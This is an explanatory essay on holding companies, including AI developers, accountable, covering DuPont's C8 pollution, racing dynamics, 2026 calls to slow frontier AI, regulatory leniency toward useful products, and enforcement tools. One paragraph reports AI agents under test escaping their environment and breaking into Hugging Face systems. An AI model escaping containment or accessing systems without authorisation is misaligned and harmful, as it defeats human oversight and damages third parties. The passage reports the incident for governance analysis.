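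From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the end of the 1970s, its scientists knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1984 the company discovered it in local drinking water. The heads of nine business units met that May to consider three options: stop using C8, keep using it but install equipment to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. DuPont carried on as before and later more than doubled production.

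Shapira and Zingales converted the sums at stake into their value in 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
| --- | --- |
| DuPont's profit from making Teflon with C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby | $369 million |
| Cost of building and running an incinerator for the waste | $18.8 million |
| Legal sanctions DuPont paid up to 2017 | About $100 million |

The health figure is deliberately low, covering only six diseases in the six closest water districts and leaving out environmental damage. Even so, the incinerator was by far the best option for society, since it would have let DuPont keep the profit and avoid much of the harm at a cost that was a small fraction of either.

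Whether polluting benefited DuPont's shareholders depended on the chance of detection. The company eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and medical programmes, but nearly all of it more than 20 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales discounted these payments at 9.8%, the 1984 interest rate on US Treasury bills, which reduces the largest, a $670 million settlement in 2017, to about $31 million. Polluting broke even if the chance of detection equalled the cost of the incinerator divided by the discounted value of the sanctions, or about 19%. If the executives thought detection less likely than that, polluting was the more profitable choice, even if they foresaw exactly what the company would pay if caught.

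Nobody knows what chance they had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%, because chemical companies often failed to report risks at the time and went unpunished. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000 of them, four times as many as in the previous 15 years together. They also point to four lucky events that made the later payments possible:

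- A family of farmers whose cattle had died found, through a relative, a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew what to look for.
- DuPont staff, including one of its own lawyers, had written candid emails without realising that a court could make the company hand them over.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a dangerous substance to claim the cost of medical checks without first proving that they were ill.
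- The lawyers spent settlement money on blood tests for residents, which led to a study of 65,000 people and linked C8 to six diseases.

If each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen together about 6% of the time. This estimate is the weakest step in the argument, because DuPont might have been sanctioned in some other way. The result also depends on the unusually high interest rates of 1984. At a rate of 5%, the same sanctions would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been worth its cost even with a much smaller chance of detection.

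The documents do not show anyone at DuPont making this calculation. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, but left out important contrary findings. The executives may have been acting on one-sided reports, of the kind that large organisations produce without anyone lying. Either way, the company had no financial reason to investigate further.

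### Why nothing stopped DuPont

Lawsuits failed to deter DuPont mainly because they came so late. People could not sue over C8, a chemical they had never heard of, and the company worked to keep them from learning about it. One of its lawyers ran workshops for staff on how to avoid leaving written records about C8. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued".

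The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using existing chemicals, including C8, unless the government had evidence of a substantial risk. In practice, that evidence had to come from the manufacturers, who had a strong incentive not to find it. When tests near the plant found C8 levels above DuPont's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, the company raised the guideline to 150.

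By the time the story came out, it could do little harm to the reputations of those responsible. National newspapers began to cover C8 seriously in 2003, when 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired from professional life. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that blamed the business executives behind the decision. The man who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s later chaired Bank of America and Shell, which cited his commitment to sustainability when they chose him.

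They conclude that reputation works best against harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain. Some AI harm is like that. If a chatbot insults its users, they can publish the evidence within minutes. A flaw in training that slightly raises the risk of a disaster years later is more like C8, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

A recent incident fits neither pattern neatly. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI disclosed the incident within months, whereas DuPont had kept silent for decades. But OpenAI's own staff had needed two months to understand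 what they were seeing, and outsiders had far less information.

A single case cannot show how often pollution pays. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because theory suggests that a large, respected company is among the least likely to behave this way. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable* argues that large companies attract more scrutiny and have more to lose, but that they can also influence the rules, and knowledge within them is so scattered that investigators struggle to prove who knew what. They tend to behave better where the rules are clear and the public is watching than where an issue is complex and the rules are vague, as is still the case for much of frontier AI safety.

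### When rivals do not slow down

A developer that would like to slow down may still resist an order to do so if its rivals can carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only its own work. A company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

The table gives an example with two companies. Each cell shows company A's profit, then company B's, in billions of euros, after subtracting the part of any expected harm that each company would bear itself.

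| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A races | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B slows down, A earns 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

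An expected penalty of more than €2 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company. If the penalty applied to both, each would be €3 billion better off and neither would pay it. If it applied only to A, A would slow down and its profit would fall from €5 billion to €3 billion, while B's would rise to €10 billion. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that binds the whole industry but fight the same rule if it binds only that company.

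The conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose racing alone earned 7, because the company that raced would suffer more of the damage if something went wrong. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A penalty might be unnecessary if each could verify what the other was doing.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a more capable version of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would act alone to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on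 safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which he thought would need government support. Third, governments worldwide would coordinate.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman also promised outside oversight similar to Anthropic's, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

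Amodei made the same argument about rival countries. In his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more. Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said he wanted to keep America ahead of China.

One would expect these statements from companies that are racing but would all prefer to slow down together, and also from companies that want credit for caution without giving anything up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was a bid for regulation that served the industry. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it made the proposal. A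 limit on everyone's pace might help the leader keep its lead, though that would not explain why its rivals agreed.

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, and so far that evidence is mixed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October prospectus to mean that it would accept the evaluators but would limit its pace only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to make AI that improves AI. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily.

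### Computing contracts

Anthropic's long-term contracts for computing power make slowing down more expensive. Press reports on the October prospectus added up these contracts in different ways. The reports gave figures of $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*), up to $567 billion in spending on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and roughly $800 billion in total (Mowshowitz). On 10 November the company amended the prospectus to show $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

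Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the three months to that date was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year if it stopped growing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, so slower demand would squeeze its margins.

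In the deterrence condition, the cost of idle computers adds to what a developer gains by refusing to slow down. Suppose the developer with €2 billion to gain rented its computers by the month instead, and could save €500 million during the delay. It would then gain €1.5 billion by skipping the delay, and the fine needed to deter it, at a 30% chance of having to pay, would fall from €6.7 billion to €5 billion.

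The contracts do not force Anthropic to race. It could probably afford a short delay, since it had about $131 billion in hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, and revenue had grown 45% in three months. During a delay, it could use the computers to run safety tests or serve existing models. A long slowdown across the industry would be harder to afford, because the company contracted for this capacity before it could know how much customers would want.

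### Whether safety pays for itself

If customers, recruits and investors reward safe companies, a developer may lose more by resisting correction than it gains. Many people believe this of business in general. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% rejected the idea that maximising profit creates large costs for outsiders, and 30% accepted it.

Amodei argues for a "race to the top" in AI. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic's growth is consistent with this, since it is known for caution and has become one of the most successful companies in the industry.

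The evidence is stronger for recruits than for customers, but even for recruits it comes from a chief executive with a company to promote. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed this partly to its models becoming less useful relative to its rivals', which suggests that many customers choose on performance. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, the company chose safety on those occasions even though it did not pay, at least in the short run.

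It also matters whom an unsafe product harms. Studies that Shapira and Zingales review find that companies suffer large reputational losses when they mistreat customers or investors, but not when they harm third parties. A business has good reason to leave a developer whose model leaks its files, but much less reason to leave one whose model slightly raises a risk that everyone shares, especially if that model is the best available. A customer who does object still needs an alternative, and *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable* argues that the market power of very large companies makes switching harder.

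## How useful products protect companies from enforcement

If millions of people rely on a product and have no alternative, a regulator that takes it off the market harms them as well as the company. The company may then have little fear of that penalty, even where the law allows it, because its managers expect that nobody will impose it.

### When a threat stops being credible

Collateral harm is the loss that a sanction against a company causes to users, workers, customers or the state. A regulator that takes this loss into account will impose a sanction only if:

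harm prevented > collateral harm

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and withdrawing the chatbot would prevent harm worth 5. Its benefits to users, including help with work, are worth 8. Withdrawing it would leave the public worse off by 3, so the regulator does nothing. If the regulator could suspend only the medical answers, it would prevent the same harm, and users would lose only good medical advice worth 2. The public would be better off by 3, so the regulator would order the suspension.

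The company can make the same calculation. Before any breach, the regulator wants the company to believe its threat to withdraw the chatbot, because then the company would fix the fault and nobody would lose anything. After a breach, carrying out the threat would do more harm than good. Managers who foresee this can ignore the threat.

This changes the result of the deterrence condition. The developer that stood to gain €2 billion by skipping a safety delay complied only because it expected a three-month withdrawal as well as a fine, lawsuits and lost customers. If its managers are sure the regulator will not order the withdrawal, the company's expected loss falls from €2.22 billion to €1.32 billion, which is less than it would gain by breaking the rule.

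Waiting can make the problem worse. If the chatbot had been worth only 3 to its users in its first year, the regulator could have withdrawn it then. Harm usually grows with use too, so popularity protects only products whose benefits grow faster than their harms.

Usefulness can protect a company by five routes:

- **Collateral harm to users:** a sanction would interrupt a service that people need.
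- **Hold-up:** a government that has come to depend on a supplier has to accept its terms.
- **Political constituency:** users lobby or vote against the sanction.
- **Financial interconnection:** the company's losses would spread to lenders, suppliers and investors.
- **National competition:** a sanction would help a rival country.

### Too big to jail

The 2002 prosecution of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen showed American prosecutors how much collateral harm a criminal charge can do. They charged the firm with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that it audited and that collapsed amid fraud. Clients began to leave before the trial, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies after a jury convicted it. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned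 the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but the firm had almost ceased to exist by then.

Under Justice Department guidelines, prosecutors were already supposed to consider collateral harm before charging a company. After Andersen collapsed, they used deferred prosecution agreements much more often. In these agreements, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company pays a penalty, reforms and stays out of trouble for a set period.

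HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, received such an agreement in 2012. It admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid about $1.9 billion, or 9% of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted an outside monitor for five years. If convicted, the bank could have lost its licence to operate in the United States. Republican staff of a congressional committee reported in 2016 that senior officials had overruled department lawyers who wanted to prosecute, partly out of fear for the financial system. Critics called banks like HSBC "too big to jail", and Eric Holder, the attorney general, told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

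The fear that a conviction would destroy a company may have been exaggerated. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked at listed companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. However, prosecutors may have charged only companies they expected to survive.

Better evidence came in 2014, when two other large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and stayed in business. Regulators had let them keep their licences. Much of the collateral harm officials feared in HSBC's case would have come from the bank losing its licence, and a bank could be convicted without losing it.

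### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited a data leak and the lack of an age check and of a legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after publishing more information about its use of data, introducing an age check and giving people a way to object to the use of their data in training.

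The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured some of the block's collateral harm by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also turned more to tools for bypassing internet restrictions, which probably explains part of the recovery. If so, the sanction did less harm because it was easy to evade.

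The suspension produced changes within a month, perhaps because the authority asked for specific measures and said it would lift the order once OpenAI took them. The order did not make OpenAI retrain the model without the disputed data, which would have cost far more. The timing also helped, because few businesses had built ChatGPT into their work by March 2023. A similar order today would interrupt much more work.

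### Users as a political force

In a 2017 article, the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry used the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Uber is a leading example in the article. The company launched in cities where its service was illegal or legally doubtful, tried to grow "too big to ban" before officials could act, and then mobilised its riders and drivers.

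In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit the growth of services like Uber. The company added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed riders the long waits it said the limit would cause. The city dropped the plan within weeks. In 2018, however, the city council capped the number of new vehicle licences. By then congestion was worse and taxi drivers' incomes had collapsed, which gave a limit supporters of its own.

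Calls from TikTok's users did not stop Congress from passing a law to force the video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business. In March 2024, while Congress was considering the bill, TikTok urged users to call their representatives, and thousands did. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and some members said the campaign had shown them how much influence the app had. The law passed in April and set a deadline of 19 January 2025 for the sale.

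The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline for less than a day. President Trump, who credited the app with helping him win young voters, then postponed enforcement five times, although the law allowed only one extension of 90 days. Companies that kept distributing the app risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of about $850 billion for its 170 million American users. But these fines could not deter companies once the government had promised not to collect them.

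In January 2026, a year late, ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. The law therefore achieved much of its purpose. TikTok's popularity contributed to the delay, as did wider negotiations with China, which came to include the sale.

AI developers may find it harder to turn their users into supporters. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht points to the industry's very poor polling and to politicians in both American parties who could gain by opposing it. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still want the government to restrain the company that makes it. Users might react differently if a regulator took away their chatbot.

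### Suppliers that a government cannot replace

Hold-up is the power of a supplier to extract concessions from a party that has come to depend on it. The standard example is the carmaker General Motors, which designed its cars around parts from suppliers such as Fisher Body. Switching suppliers was then expensive, so the suppliers could demand better terms. General Motors eventually bought Fisher Body.

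*Private Profits and Public Business* (Kovvali and Macey, 2025) argues that governments face the same problem but rarely respond as General Motors did. They usually try to control essential companies from outside, through contracts and regulation. These methods fail for two reasons. Officials cannot foresee every problem when they set the terms, particularly when a project needs new technology. And once the project is under way, threats to punish or replace the company are no longer believable.

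They trace the problem through four industries.

| Industry | Why the government depends on the company | How its threats fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric utilities | One company owns the network | Regulators let it recover the cost of its mistakes from customers |
| Defence | Few companies can build a major weapon, and the chosen one gains expertise that others lack | The government pays for cost overruns to get the weapon finished |
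| Banks | The failure of a large bank could cause a financial crisis | The government rescues the bank or its creditors |
| Drug makers | Public programmes have committed themselves to buying treatments | Companies can charge high prices, often behind patents |

Utilities give the clearest examples. Regulators let a utility earn a set return on what it invests. At a 10% return, a $100 investment earns $10 and a $1,000 investment earns $100, even if the larger project is no more useful. Trimming trees near power lines could prevent a wildfire, but it reduces the company's profit unless the regulator has agreed to cover the cost. Shareholders therefore have reason to favour expensive projects over cheap precautions.

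Punishing a company afterwards does not fully correct this. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter over a fatal wildfire and went through bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally wipes out shareholders, but PG&E's kept a substantial part of the reorganised company. Kovvali and Macey note that harsher treatment might have raised the company's borrowing costs, which its customers would have paid. A nuclear project in Georgia ran $17 billion over budget, but the state had already committed so much that finishing the plant may have been cheaper than stopping.

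A government can make itself dependent on a few companies, as the US did in defence. In 1993, Pentagon officials told contractors to expect less work after the Cold War and encouraged them to merge. Mergers then reduced 51 companies to five, which by 2021 were receiving more than $100 billion a year. Each merger might have saved money at the time, but together they left the government with few other suppliers.

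Kovvali and Macey conclude that the state should sometimes have a say inside such companies. Their options include:

- power for officials to dismiss executives or reclaim their pay
- a public representative on the board, perhaps with a veto over major decisions
- a legal duty on directors to serve the public as well as shareholders
- public ownership of the factories, patents and other assets that a replacement supplier would need
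- public ownership of the whole company

Each of these powers lets the government act without interrupting the service. For example, a utility can keep supplying electricity after the government dismisses its chief executive. But officials may lack the expertise to use these powers well, and companies would have more reason to try to influence those officials. Officials may also not use the powers at all. The Federal Reserve can remove bankers but, according to Kovvali and Macey, has never removed a senior executive of a major American bank.

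This diagnosis only partly applies to AI developers. Governments do not set their prices or guarantee their profits, and several companies sell models of similar ability. AI developers most resemble defence suppliers, whose customers build one company's product into their own systems and then find it hard to remove.

### Too big to fail

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government would rescue it. That status can protect it from punishment as well as from the consequences of its own mistakes. A regulator considering an order that might bring the company down would have to weigh the losses to its lenders, suppliers and investors.

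Debate about OpenAI in these terms intensified in November 2025, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop". David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout. Altman denied having or wanting a government guarantee and wrote that if the company failed, others would carry on.

The economic argument rests on debt, because many AI chips serve as collateral for loans. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, the economist Daleep Singh, a former American security official, describes how trouble at OpenAI might spread. If OpenAI stumbled, its rivals would feel less pressure to buy chips. Demand would fall, the chips used as collateral would lose value, and lenders would lose money if borrowers could not repay. Singh nevertheless doubted that the government would rescue the company.

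*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes how the largest AI, cloud and chip companies also own parts of one another, so a problem at one can quickly reach the rest. Pension funds and life insurers are exposed through the private funds that lend to data centres. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI was worth $135 billion after the 2025 reorganisation. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's reported earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

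Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout comes. Politicians become more reluctant to withdraw support from AI if they might be blamed for a stock market crash, and investors feel safer putting money in. Both effects depend on keeping the possibility of a bailout vague. Friar's remark forced the White House to take a position, which made the implied promise less believable.

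It is also doubtful that a government would rescue an AI developer. Governments have saved companies that employed many voters, such as the American carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or that had strategic value, such as the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs relatively few people, and other companies could take over its data centres and staff more easily than they could reuse a car factory. A bailout would also be unpopular because the public dislikes the AI industry.

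Ramzanali contrasted trillions of dollars of planned investment with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. Anthropic has since taken in about four times its 2025 revenue in a single quarter, so a collapse for lack of customers now looks less likely. But its computing contracts have also grown, so more suppliers and lenders would lose money if it failed.

The debate has mostly concerned bailouts and offers no clear case of a regulator sparing OpenAI for fear of a crash, so the idea that such fear would deter enforcement remains a prediction. It is most plausible when enforcement would mean withdrawing a main product for a long time, which could leave a company unable to pay its debts. A fine of 3% of turnover would be unlikely to do that.

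### The appeal to national competition

Companies can also argue that punishing them would help a foreign rival. Leicht compares OpenAI with the East India Company, which Britain supported with subsidies and protective laws in the 1770s because its collapse would have weakened the empire. He accepts that the United States has a real interest in keeping its companies at the frontier of AI, but it is less clear that the country needs any particular one of them.

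The argument against sanctioning a single company is weaker than it first appears. If a regulator withdrew one American model and its customers moved to another American one, the United States would lose little of its lead. It would lose more if the punished company were far ahead of the others, or if the company's failure frightened investors away from the whole industry, as Leicht thinks OpenAI's failure probably would.

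The appeal is strongest against a rule that would slow every American developer, which Amodei warned could let Chinese projects overtake them. Yet companies racing each other prefer such a rule to a penalty on only one of them.

### The Pentagon drops Anthropic

In 2026, the US government acted against an AI supplier on which it depended heavily. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

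- On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept the Pentagon's term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon's reasons amounted to a fear of hold-up. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, pointed out that Anthropic could alter the model, and wrote that the company had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He said this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch" and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

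Removing Claude took slightly longer than the planned 180 days, which ended on 2 September. About a week later, Michael said that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By mid-October, an executive at Palantir, a contractor that had built Claude into a military data system, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to play down the disruption, and no independent measure of it is public.

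Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, her ruling let the Pentagon stop buying Claude but did not let the government order other agencies to cut ties with the company, or bar military contractors from unrelated business with it.

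On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier could pose a risk under that law without any bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the designation stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it.

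Several circumstances made it easier for the government to act. OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to take over the work. The Pentagon gave itself six months to switch, and it bore most of the burden of switching. Everyone else could keep using Claude, so no large group of users had reason to protest. Withdrawing Claude from the whole country would have been much harder.

The sanction removed Anthropic from the Pentagon's systems, but it did not make the company accept the term. The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, which was nearly $20 billion. By the third quarter, the company took in the contract's value in little more than a day. A supplier with so many other customers can afford to lose one, even the US military. The threat to Anthropic's business with military contractors was more serious, but Judge Lin blocked the broadest version of it.

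The case also complicates the proposal to give the state a say inside companies, because officials could use it to weaken a company's safeguards as well as to strengthen them. Hegseth was trying to remove two of Anthropic's restrictions on dangerous uses. If the Pentagon had held a seat on Anthropic's board with a veto, it could have pressed the same demand in private. Judge Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same designation.

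### When leniency is justified

An authority that spares a useful company may be right to do so. A regulator that withdrew the chatbot in the first example to look tough would have left the public worse off by 3. Many of HSBC's customers and staff had done nothing wrong, and neither had most of Arthur Andersen's employees.

But the simple rule applies to one case at a time. Suppose that withdrawing the chatbot would also persuade two other developers to fix faults that would each have caused harm of 5. The public would still lose 3 in the first case, but the sanction would prevent harm of 10 in the others. A regulator that decides each case separately leaves out this gain and will be too lenient whenever other companies are watching.

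Outsiders can look for four signs that restraint is a choice and not a loss of control:

- The authority has estimated the harm it is tolerating and can say how much worse it would have to become before it acted.
- It has considered narrower sanctions before deciding to do nothing.
- The company changes its conduct anyway.
- The authority becomes more able to act as time passes, for example because it is lining up alternative suppliers.

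Italy did well on these signs, because its authority lifted the block only after OpenAI had made specific changes, and it could still act again. HSBC's case is mixed. The bank had to reform under a monitor, but officials seem to have treated prosecution as unthinkable even though the bank could have been convicted without losing its licence. The TikTok postponements did badly at first, because the president extended the deadline further than Congress had allowed while the risk Congress had identified was no smaller. The eventual change of ownership improves the assessment, but it came a year late and only after ByteDance had seen that the deadline could move.

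Georgia's nuclear plant is the clearest case of a regulator losing control. Each further billion may have been worth spending, since an unfinished reactor produces nothing. But if finishing is always cheaper than stopping, the regulator will never refuse to let the company pass its costs on to customers.

### Making sanctions usable

Authorities can regain control by reducing the collateral harm of a sanction before they need to impose it. If users of the chatbot had a substitute that gave them 6 of the 8 units of benefit they got from it, they would lose only 2 when it was withdrawn. The sanction would then be worth imposing, because it would still prevent a harm of 5.

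Michael told Vincent that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model. Having a second supplier costs more in a normal year, much as insurance does. It protects the customer only if they practise switching and the alternatives don't share the same fault. If every developer skipped the same safety test, switching between them wouldn't help.

Competition policy can protect these alternatives. Kovvali and Macey want merger reviewers to consider whether a merger would leave the government more exposed to hold-up, as well as whether it would raise prices. Sharma would use competition law to undo the cross-holdings between AI and cloud companies, so that one company's losses would not spread to the others.

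Public ownership of the assets is less promising for AI than for weapons. A government could keep a copy of a model and run it without the developer's help, but the copy would soon become outdated. The appeals court likewise said that the Pentagon could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber". A saved copy would be more useful as a temporary replacement while customers moved elsewhere.

Large American banks have to write "living wills", which explain how the authorities could wind them up without a wider crisis. A frontier developer could prepare a similar continuity plan for the withdrawal of a model. The plan would list the hospitals, utilities and public agencies that rely on the model, with a replacement for each and the time needed to switch. A regulator could then test the plan by asking a few customers to switch for a day. Even a good plan does not bind officials in an emergency,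 and governments have often chosen to rescue banks instead of winding them up.

A regulator can restrict one function as a penalty and leave the rest of the service running. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions law in 2014 and paid almost $9 billion. New York's regulator also barred parts of the bank, mainly in oil and gas finance, from clearing payments in dollars for a year, while the rest of the bank kept operating. A regulator could similarly stop an AI developer from signing up new customers, switch off a model's ability to act on other computer systems, or block the next release while the current one stays in use.

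An authority needs detailed information to impose narrow sanctions, and it may not have that information when it decides to act. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic because the alternative was to examine every possible use of Claude by each main contractor, which would be slow and expensive. A regulator that already knew who used a model, and for what, could act against one use instead of having to choose between a total ban and doing nothing.

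## Enforcement tools compared

Authorities have about ten common tools for correcting a company. The tools differ in who pays for them, how much they hurt users, and how much an authority has to find out before it can use them.

### Tools that take money

A fine is a single sum that a company pays for a breach. It deters only if the amount, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. Users can keep using the product, and the authority does not need to know how to fix it. However, the shareholders pay the fine, rather than the executives who chose to break the rule.

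A daily penalty keeps growing until the breach ends, which removes the reward for stalling if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a developer earns €20 million a day from a feature that breaks a safety rule. Once it has paid a fine of €900 million, it has no financial reason to remove the feature unless it expects another fine. With a penalty of €25 million a day, it would lose €5 million each day it kept the feature. Real daily penalties can be too small for this. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €4.1 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion.

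Private lawsuits make the company pay the people it has harmed. Awards depend on the harm or on the number of victims, so they can exceed the cap on a regulator's fines. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Claimants also investigate so that the regulator doesn't have to. But they can sue only if they know that somebody has harmed them, and DuPont's neighbours didn't know this for decades.

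### Tools that act on the product

An order to change a product requires the company to fix a fault while it keeps selling. An order to withdraw takes the product off the market, sometimes only until the fault is fixed. A market ban stops the company from selling any product in a country or to a group of customers. All three work even on a company with no money, because they restrict what it may sell. They also have drawbacks for users, and to order a change, the authority must know which one would help.

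Deletion orders make a company destroy a model that it built unlawfully, whereas a fine would let the company keep it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, imposed a deletion order on Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, in 2021. The commission alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

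Deletion is harder to apply to a frontier model. The authority would have to show which data went into the model, and the developer may already have used the model's output to train the next one. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books required the company to destroy the files it had downloaded, but not its models.

### Tools that act on people and ownership

Personal liability puts executives' own money, careers or freedom at risk if there is a breach. It still works when the company cannot pay, and it can punish a manager who has already collected a bonus. The main obstacle is proving who knew what. American food law avoids this problem by holding executives responsible for dangers they had the authority to prevent. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in one of its warehouses. Larger fines deter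 executives only if the company cannot pay on their behalf.

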